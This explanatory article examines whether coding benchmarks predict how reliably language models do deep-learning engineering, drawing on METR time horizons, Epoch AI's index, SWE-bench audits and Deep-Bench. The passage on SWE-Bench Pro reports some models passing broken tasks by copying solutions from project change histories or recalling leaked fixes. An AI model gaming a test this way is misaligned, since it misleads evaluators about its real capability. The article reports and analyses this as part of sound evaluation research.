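# Do programming benchmarks predict how reliably language models do real deep-learning engineering?

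## What benchmarks score and what deep-learning engineers do

A programming benchmark is a fixed set of coding tasks with automatic scoring. Companies that develop language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish benchmark scores to show how well their new models write code, and customers use the scores to compare models. Deep-learning engineering is a narrower field that covers preparing data for neural networks (programs that learn their behaviour from examples) and building, training, debugging, evaluating and serving them. Serving means running a finished network so that other people or programs can use it. Most benchmark tasks are short or tightly specified, whereas a training run may take days, its goal may be as vague as "make it better", and faulty code often runs without an error message.

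Whether programming benchmarks predict how reliably models do deep-learning engineering matters to teams about to hand their training code to a model, and to forecasters who use coding scores to estimate when AI will carry out AI research by itself. *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer, notes that the group behind the AI 2027 scenario regards one coding measure, from the research non-profit METR, as the best available basis for forecasting very capable AI. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) identifies the central issue as how far progress on work that a computer can check carries over to work that it can't.

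### What the benchmarks contain

The best-known set of single-function problems is HumanEval, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They wrote its 164 Python problems by hand because models train on much of the public code on GitHub, which already includes solutions to many published puzzles. For each problem, the model receives a function's name, its inputs and a short description, such as adding up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. The model writes the function, and a program runs unit tests, which compare the function's output with the right answer. HumanEval averages 7.7 tests per problem. A later variant, HumanEval+, has the same number of problems but about 775 tests for each, according to Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2024) in *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation*. Nine of the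 fourteen benchmarks they classify consist of single functions or methods. They also complain that published comparisons often conflict and hardly reflect what users experience.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* to get closer to a programmer's ordinary work. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 2,294 that had been accepted, resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. For each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, and has to produce an edit that passes the tests. The human fixes are small, averaging about 33 lines. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team later released a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, because some tests were too specific and some issue descriptions too vague (*Repository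 Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver*, 2024). The cleanup made scores more trustworthy, but it also removed some of the vagueness that engineers have to deal with.

For longer tasks, evaluators test agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a terminal, running code and reacting to the results. Its scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a search procedure, and a score on a long task depends on both the model and the scaffold. Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks at METR for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person seconds. Transforming data from one format to another takes just under an hour. One eight-hour task is to speed up a trading simulation by writing custom code for graphics chips, and seven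 others are problems in machine-learning research engineering. A program scores every task.

### One project, from data loading to serving

Suppose a factory wants a neural network to spot bad solder joints in photographs of circuit boards. An engineer starts with the data-loading code, which reads the photographs, resizes them and pairs each one with its label, "good" or "faulty". A wrong file path stops the program at once, but if a sorting mistake pairs photographs with the wrong labels, the program keeps running, and the engineer finds out only after training, when the network does little better than guessing. If photographs of the same board end up in both the training set and the test set, the network can score well by recognising boards it has already seen. The engineer may never notice this mistake, because the only sign of it is a good test score.

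Next the engineer builds the network out of layers. If one layer's output doesn't fit the next layer's input, the first batch of photographs triggers an error within seconds. Other mistakes don't trigger an error. If the engineer accidentally leaves a layer frozen, or averages the loss (the quantity that training reduces) over the wrong dimension, the network will often still learn, but less well.

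Training then runs for hours or days on expensive chips. A batch that is too large usually exhausts the memory within minutes. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the network, and a rate that is too high may ruin the run on its second day. If the saved checkpoints lack some of the information needed to resume training, nobody notices until a machine fails.

Debugging is slow for the same reason. When accuracy levels off at 91%, the engineer can't look up what it should have been. The cause could be bad labels, a network that is too small, or a bug, and testing each guess takes another training run. Results also vary with the random numbers used to set up training, so a small improvement may be luck.

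To evaluate the network, the engineer runs it on photographs held back from training. If the engineer has already used those photographs to pick the best of twenty versions, the reported accuracy will be too high, and no error message will appear. The network then goes into service on the production line, where monitoring software immediately shows whether it responds and how fast. If the camera software orders the colours differently from the training code, the network still responds but makes more mistakes. The factory may not learn of this until customers return boards, and may never learn of it if nobody traces the returns to the network.

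Silent faults are mistakes that let code run to the end but make the trained model or the measured result wrong. A unit test catches one only if somebody thought to write that test. METR's tasks are also tidier than the factory's project. In the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a novel situation or a limited resource. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8% lower than the task's length would predict, though messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation.

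### Capability and reliability

A model can give a different answer each time it attempts the same task, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) points out that many papers on agents report a success rate from a single run. With repeated attempts, researchers can estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task passes its tests, and all-k success, the chance that all k attempts pass. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced the all-k measure, under the name pass^k, in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents.

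If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them pass, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

all-k success = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. Researchers average the result over all the tasks in a benchmark.

If a model passes seven of ten attempts at a task, its pass@3 is 1 − 1/120, or 99%, because only one of the C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three attempts contains only failures. Its all-3 success is 35/120, or 29%, because C(7, 3) = 35 of those trios contain only successes. The model can almost certainly do the task, but it will probably fail at least once in three tries, so pass@3 describes its capability and all-3 success describes its reliability.

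Which figure matters depends on whether anyone can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k is equivalent to having an oracle that knows the unit tests pick the best of k answers. HumanEval includes those tests, but at the factory, choosing between three versions of the training code could require three training runs, and the version that leaks test photographs into the training set might well look best. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that the formulas also hold only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. An agent that overwrites a shared checkpoint violates this condition.

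Averages can also hide differences between tasks. If a model always solves seven tasks out of ten and never solves the other three, its pass@3 and its all-3 success are both 70%. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight of eight attempts. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the model would have succeeded on all eight attempts only about 2% of the time, so there must have been some tasks it nearly always got right. Consistency can also depend on the type of task. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on one group of tasks and steadier on another, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse.

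### The time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. To measure it, Kwa and colleagues first had professionals with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Then each agent attempted each task about eight times. Some tasks yield a grade instead of a pass or a fail, such as how low a loss the agent reached in training a network. For these the researchers set a threshold at human performance, and anything short of it counted as failure. Finally they fitted a curve to each agent's results:

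p(success) = σ((log h − log t) · β)

In this formula, t is the task's human time and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Fitting gives h and β. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms and β = 1, the formula reduces to h/(h + t), and an agent with a one-hour horizon completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. This is close to the real curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model for which Kwa and colleagues measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%.

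A two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of the tasks, not the time the agent spends on them. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When METR ran an agent with GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, on tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project. On a few issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

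The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than the exact number of hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that an expert supplied the human time for 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged suite, because valid timings were unavailable. The paper also finds that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, includes the failed human attempts that METR leaves out, which raises the horizons by 28–47%. The time that horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every variation. Long tasks are also scarce, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026)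 gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for one model's horizon.

### Order, level and error mix

A benchmark could predict the order of models on deep-learning work (which model does better), the level (how often a model succeeds), or the error mix (which kinds of mistakes a model makes). The invented figures below show how a benchmark can predict the order but not the level.

| Model | Benchmark tasks passed | Deep-learning jobs completed |
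|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 45% |
| B | 80% | 20% |
| C | 70% | 15% |

A team that only has to choose between A, B and C will choose correctly using the benchmark column. The same column would badly mislead a manager who has to decide how much checking to pay for. No fixed discount would correct it, because A's score on real engineering work is half its benchmark score, B's is a quarter and C's is about a fifth. A forecaster who asks when models will work without supervision also needs the scores on real work.

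Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern within their own tasks. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but on tasks of under an hour, success rates rose over time by the same 40 percentage points in the messier and cleaner groups. This is encouraging for the use of benchmarks to rank models, but it is weaker evidence about the factory's project, because even the messiest tasks were scored automatically.

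People who design checks need to know which kinds of errors a model makes, because a silent fault can ruin a whole run, while a crash in the first minute wastes little time. Two models with similar scores may fail on different tasks. In one of the SWE-bench experiments by Jimenez and colleagues, Claude 2 resolved 110 issues and a smaller model, SWE-Llama 13b, resolved 91, yet Claude 2 solved only 42% of the issues that SWE-Llama did. The mix of errors also changes from one generation of models to the next. When Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause, 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for the later model o1. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task early or submitting work without checking it, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. But o1's failures were on harder tasks, which may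 explain the shift as much as the change of model does.

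## Why a benchmark score might or might not carry over

HumanEval and SWE-bench contain nothing like the factory's solder-joint project. Their scores could still predict how well a model would handle it if doing well on both depends on the same underlying ability. Researchers have looked for such an ability in large tables of benchmark scores.

### Scores that rise and fall together

Researchers usually compare two benchmarks by rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the models in the same order, 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a positive correlation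 in all 28 pairs among eight benchmarks. Psychologists see the same pattern in people's results on mental tests and call the shared component g, for general intelligence.

Epoch AI condenses the pattern into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It borrows the method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. The formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is:

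score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function from the time-horizon formula. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of small machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that is equally difficult on this scale. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 more to do so on ARC-AGI.

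Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so a program estimates them for all the models and benchmarks together by fitting the formula as closely as possible to the known scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about seven scores per model, but two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through a third that shares a benchmark with each. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs fixed points, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and reports a range of plausible values for each model.

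Ho and colleagues also tested whether their capability figure predicts a measure outside the index, METR's time horizon. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models, and it explained 85% of the variation among the rest (R² = 0.85). The median for single benchmarks was 62%. SWE-bench Verified alone had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. Anyone predicting long-task performance should therefore use many scores, including ones unrelated to code. But METR's tasks are also scored automatically, so the result shows that benchmarks predict another benchmark. Forecasters dispute how far ECI trends apply to work inside AI laboratories.

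### Forecasting a score on a new benchmark

The ECI is mainly useful for ranking models. In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) try to predict the actual score a model will get on a benchmark that nobody has run yet.

Suppose an old benchmark has 80 text-processing problems, of which a model solves 90%, and 20 numerical problems, of which it solves 50%. The model's score is 82%. If a new benchmark contains equal numbers of the two types, giving each type half the weight produces a forecast of 70%, before anyone has written a test for the new problems. Shi and colleagues do the same thing without sorting problems into types. One neural network learns how the old benchmark's prompts (the task texts) are distributed, and another does so for the new benchmark's prompts. Each old result then gets the weight

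w(t) = p_new(t) / p_old(t)

where p is the probability of prompt t under each distribution. The weighted average of the old scores is the forecast. The researchers cap the largest weights so that a few unusual prompts can't dominate it.

Across four sizes of Code Llama, an older family of coding models, the forecasts of CodeBLEU scores were off by an average of 1.1 points out of 100. CodeBLEU measures how closely an answer resembles a reference solution. Shi and colleagues tested pass@1 only on the smallest model, where the forecasts were off by about two points.

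The test was also easy because scores on the two benchmarks differed little. The researchers forecast benchmark A from benchmark B and then B from A, and several of the simpler methods they tried for comparison made errors of equal size and opposite sign in the two directions. This happens when a method guesses that the new score will equal the old one, and these guesses missed by only 1.7 points on average.

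The formula also requires the old benchmark to include every kind of prompt in the new one. If a kind is missing, its p_old is zero and there is no old result to reweight. For example, HumanEval consists of 164 short functions, so reweighting its results can't show how well a model would handle a two-day training run. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the method on very different coding scenarios.

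### One ability, or many skills trained together

Correlated scores don't prove that a single ability exists. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds, and scores would rise together in both. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate skills, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The difference matters a lot for the factory, because in the contingent world a model is good at finding mislabelled photographs only if its developer trained it on something similar.

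Epoch AI analyzed the benchmark scores with principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of their variation as possible. The first component captured about half the variance, and its largest weights were all positive. The second, which was only borderline significant, separated Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's. The Claude models did well on agent tasks and less well on images and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI took this as a little evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. The evidence is thin, and it comes from models no newer than GPT-5.

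The ECI's errors show the same specialisation. The formula underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Epoch AI therefore also publishes a software-engineering version of the index, which recalculates each model's capability from coding benchmarks alone. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model that scores higher on this version than on the general index is better at coding benchmarks than its other results suggest.

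Whether a score carries over also depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, warns that a high score on a benchmark without it may be "irrelevant or even misleading". One check is whether tests of the same thing agree with each other more than tests of different things do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that capability benchmarks often fail this check. For example, rankings on two reasoning benchmarks agreed no better than rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, which is consistent with one general ability affecting both. But in some cases benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same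 subject. Nearly all coding benchmarks also share a format, in which the model gets a written task and submits code that is checked by running tests. Some of the agreement between them may therefore reflect skill at that format, which would be of little help in real deep-learning engineering.

A model's general ability is a poor guide to which kinds of coding task it will fail. *DevBench* (2026) compared results on six types of coding task across 54 combinations of model and programming language. Scores for understanding what code is for had a rank correlation of 0.74 with scores for continuing a pattern in existing code, but only 0.16 with scores for using software libraries. Models with similar total scores can therefore fail at different types of task. Deep-learning code relies heavily on libraries such as PyTorch, which is one reason to test it separately, as Deep-Bench does.

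### Tasks chosen because a program can check them

Benchmark designers need tasks that a program can score, which excludes a lot of real work. Transformer quotes METR's own list of the differences: very few of its tasks penalize a single mistake, none involves working with or against other agents, and the environment usually changes only when the agent changes it. A single mistake does more harm in a training run than in most of these tasks.

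Automatic checking also affects which tasks models improve at. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Companies can do this easily when a program can check the result, so models may improve faster at checkable tasks than at other tasks.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers some support. Progress on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. These models improved two to three times as fast as other models. WeirdML, which tests machine-learning code, showed no acceleration. It is closer to the factory's project than the other three, but it is also scored automatically, so it isn't a clean example of work that is hard to check. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML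 showed no acceleration because it allows only five submissions and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The WeirdML data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

If companies improve checkable skills fastest, benchmark scores overstate how often models succeed at other work, and the gap grows with each generation. Model rankings are more likely to carry over, at least while rival companies train in similar ways. Benchmarks are least reliable for predicting which kinds of mistakes models make, since they can't count mistakes that their checkers don't detect.

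### Leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of a benchmark that stopped being a useful measure. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 for the benchmark. Developers of leading models then routinely reported their scores on it. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting these scores and asked other developers to stop too, for reasons it explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

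The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the limits of the models or flaws in the problems explained the slow progress. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed from the original in some detail. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for behavior that the description did not specify. One task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

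These percentages refer to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, out of 500 in the benchmark. 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. A model that solved all the remaining problems would score about 84%, so a score of 80.9% left only about three points for real improvement.

Some models passed the faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns per problem. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems, and Gemini did so when given only a problem's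 ID. The problems come from public code, which many model developers use as training data.

OpenAI's examples show that answers leaked, but not how many points each model gained as a result. Leaks and tests that reject correct solutions distort scores more together than either does alone, because a model that remembers the original fix passes such a test, while a model that works out its own fix fails. The order of models near the top of the table therefore depends partly on which ones saw more of the answers. Leaks also make scores too high as a guide to performance on a company's private training code, where models have no leaked answers to remember.

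OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. In its audit, AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, marked 27.4% as broken, and human engineers marked 34.1%. A model that solved only the sound tasks could not score much above 70%, so the leading models must have been passing some of the broken ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. METR's measurements could also be affected, since Transformer points out that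 about a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's tasks, have public solutions.

Some broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro had tests that were too strict, but for 9.4% of the benchmark, the reviewers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. Overly strict tests lower scores and weak tests raise them, so nobody can correct a score without knowing the balance between the two. Weak tests are the bigger worry for deep-learning work because they let silent faults through.

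Even good tests measure only part of what an engineer wants. *COMPASS* (2025) scored 3,200 submissions on correctness, speed and code quality. The correlation between correctness and quality was −0.01 for o4-mini-high, and the highest for any model was 0.36. Rankings also depend on the scoring rule. GSO and SWE-fficiency both test how well agents can make code run faster. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compared the eight submissions that appear on both and found a rank correlation of only 0.45. Rescoring the SWE-fficiency results with a rule like GSO's, which counts a task as passed only if the new code matches a reference speed, raised the correlation to 0.76, so much of the disagreement in ranking came from the scoring rules.

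### Saturation and narrow comparisons

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. According to Epoch AI, this tends to happen within one to three years. The ECI formula shows how differences in scores shrink near the maximum. ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a rise in capability from 145 to 150 lifts the expected score from 48% to 72%, while a rise from 160 to 165 lifts it only from about 96% to 98%. On a benchmark the size of HumanEval, a 96% score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so a two-point gap could easily be luck. A score of 98% also doesn't show how well a model would do on harder work, since a slightly better model and a vastly better one would score about the same.

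A benchmark can lose much of its value for ranking well before it saturates. Studies of correlation often include models from many years, and almost any test can tell a 2019 model from a 2025 one. Epoch AI warns that this inflates its own correlations. A company choosing a model today compares only a few of the best, and their scores lie close together. Statisticians call the result range restriction. If the correlation is r in the full group, and u is the spread (standard deviation) of benchmark scores in the narrow group divided by their spread in the full group, then:

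r_narrow = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

Suppose benchmark scores and success at deep-learning work have a correlation of 0.9 across all models. The benchmark then accounts for 0.9² = 81% of the variance in success, and other things account for 19%. Among models whose scores have only 30% of the original standard deviation, the benchmark's part shrinks to 0.81 × 0.3² = 0.073, while the other part stays at 0.19. The benchmark then accounts for 0.073 / 0.263 = 28% of the variance, so the correlation falls to √0.28 ≈ 0.53. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the chance that the higher-scoring of two models is also better at deep-learning work drops from 86% to 68%.

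The formula assumes that the relation is a straight line and that the scatter around it is the same everywhere. Under those assumptions, predictions of a model's engineering performance are no less accurate in the narrow group, because the line and the scatter are the same. But the differences between the candidates are now small compared with the scatter, so the candidates are harder to rank. Range restriction is therefore a problem for a team choosing between this month's leading models, but it matters much less to a forecaster comparing one year with the next.

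*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) may provide a real case. The study took ten base models, not yet trained as agents, and tested which coding benchmarks predicted the finished agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Benchmark given to the base model | What it tests | Rank correlation with the finished agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| RepoBench | completing code that depends on other files | 0.83 |
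| CRUXEval-O | predicting what a program will output | 0.76 |
| MBPP | writing short functions | 0.09 |
| HumanEval | writing short functions | −0.39 |

Base models that scored higher on HumanEval tended to become worse agents. Yu and colleagues attribute the weak predictions to the narrow range of benchmark scores. MBPP scores ranged only from 67% to 86%, while the finished agents scored from 39% to 81%. The narrow range can't be the whole explanation, because RepoBench scores varied even less, from 73% to 83%, and RepoBench predicted agent performance best.

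A benchmark probably also predicts better when it resembles the final task. Yu and colleagues got better predictions by placing each base model partway through a successful agent's work. The probability the model gave to the edit that solved the task correlated at 0.96 with the finished agent's score. Their best result, 0.99, came from letting the model continue from that point, with 16 attempts at each of a set of SWE-bench Verified tasks. For Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the probability measure reached only 0.83. These figures are imprecise because they come from ten models, each trained further by its own developer. They are still a good reason not to use HumanEval to predict how well an agent will work on a large codebase, let alone on a training system.

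The measure of real work can also be close to its ceiling, which leaves little room for a better model to improve it. In June 2026 a US export-control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracks the pull requests of 297 Fable 5 users and compares them with those of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

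This is only limited evidence against benchmarks, because about 93% of these users' pull requests were already being merged within a week before Fable 5 came out, so the share could hardly rise. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own authors, usually without anyone else's approval, which makes a merge a weak sign of quality. Hua also measured the number of merged pull requests, which has no such ceiling, across six other model upgrades. Developers who switched to the new model merged 2.4% more per week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. A dramatic gain in output is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. The count also doesn't show whether developers gave the better models harder work.

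### Errors that add up over long work

Short tasks give a model few chances to go wrong. Suppose a project has 20 steps, all of which have to be right, and a model gets each step right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody repairs them, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the model notices and repairs four errors in five, only 1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance rises to 0.99²⁰, or 82%.

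| Success per step | Errors repaired | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | none | 36% |
| 97% | none | 54% |
| 98% | none | 67% |
| 95% | four in five | 82% |

A benchmark of single steps would score these models between 95% and 98%, but their success rates over 20 steps range from 36% to 82%. Such a benchmark greatly overstates how often they complete long tasks, and it can also rank them in the wrong order. The model that repairs its errors succeeds more often over 20 steps than the one with 98% success per step, although it makes more than twice as many mistakes along the way. Agent benchmarks do better because they let a model run its code and react to the result. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) goes further by testing ten models on 280 chains of coding tasks, with eight attempts at each chain.

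Real agents' success rates fall more slowly with task length than a constant error rate would predict. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, and a 50% time horizon of one hour, it would complete about 6% of four-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost exactly that horizon, but the curve that Kwa and colleagues fitted for it gives about 20%. Repaired errors could explain the difference, and so could variation between tasks, since some four-hour tasks are long but easy. The curve alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

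How many of its errors a model can repair depends on how many cause a visible failure. In the factory's project, an agent can fix a wrong file path in minutes because the program stops with an error message, but nothing alerts it to mislabelled photographs. If four in five of the model's errors cause a visible failure and it repairs all of those, the remaining fifth are the only errors left in the finished system. A breakdown of errors from a benchmark of first attempts would consist mostly of crashes, so engineers at the factory who relied on it would focus on the mistakes that matter least.

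## Deep-learning functions: scores and types of error

*Deep-Bench* provides this kind of error breakdown for deep-learning code. It has the same format as HumanEval, but every function comes from a deep-learning project. Daghighfarsoodeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested four models on it, compared the results with scores on an older data-science benchmark, and sorted one model's failures by type. Their results bear on how models rank, how high they score and which kinds of errors they make. The scores are out of date, since the best of the four models was GPT-4o, from 2024.

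In 2023, Shin, Wei and colleagues noted that researchers were testing code-generating models mainly on general programming, so it was unclear whether the reported accuracy held for machine learning. They scored the models' code by its similarity to a reference answer. Daghighfarsoodeh (2025), in a master's thesis that extends Deep-Bench, *Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs for Deep Learning Code Generation with DL-Bench*, points out that this method is weak because two very different programs can do the same job and a tiny edit can break a program. Deep-Bench scores code with tests instead.

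### From GitHub projects to benchmark tasks

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues started from the 1,000 most popular deep-learning projects on GitHub, found through 30 tags such as "pytorch" and "computer-vision". They picked 160 with good documentation and an average of at least three tests per function. Software then located the test files and traced which of the project's functions each test called. This produced over 2,000 candidate functions, each with a solution and tests that the project's developers had written. They discarded general-purpose code, such as functions that read text files, and ended up with 520 functions from 30 projects. Each function has at least three tests, and the average is six.

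Many of the functions had no description adequate for a prompt, so the researchers had GPT-4o draft prompts from the finished code and any developers' comments. Four of the researchers then checked that each prompt gave enough information to write the function, specified the input and output formats, and covered errors and unusual cases. One prompt is for a function that sets given coordinates in an image to a given colour and returns the image.

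A prompt written from the answer is far more specific than the instructions an engineer usually gets. Nobody at the factory could describe the data-loading function in such detail before working out what it should do. On the other hand, a sensible solution can fail if the prompt omits a detail that the tests check. GPT-4o may also have had a small advantage because it drafted the prompts it later answered.

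### Same order, about half the level

The older benchmark is DS-1000, a set of 1,000 problems from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Most of its solutions are only a few lines long. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues measured pass@1, the share of tasks solved on a single attempt:

| Model | DS-1000 | Deep-Bench | Deep-Bench score as a share of DS-1000 score |
|---|---|---|---|
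| GPT-4o | 60% | 31% | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% | 28% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 21% | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 15% | 0.75 |

The four models ranked in the same order on the deep-learning functions as on DS-1000, but three of their scores fell by almost half. Halving the DS-1000 scores gives close to the right result for those three models, but gives 10% for Mistral 7B, which scored 15%.

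The agreement on order is weak evidence. Mistral 7B is a tenth the size of Llama 3.1 70B, so almost any test would rank it lower. GPT-4o leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by only three points, and each score, based on 520 functions, has a sampling error of about two points.

Daghighfarsoodeh's thesis, which renames Deep-Bench to DL-Bench, gives a better test because it covers seven models, several of them close in ability. It also repeats the Deep-Bench measurement five times.

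| Model | DS-1000 | Deep-Bench, first run | Deep-Bench, average of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 61.0% | 36.9% | 35.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.7% | 31.4% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 31.2% | 30.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.9% | 30.3% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.9% | 27.5% | 26.7% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 39.3% | 26.1% | 23.9% |
| Qwen Coder | 57.3% | 23.4% | 22.8% |

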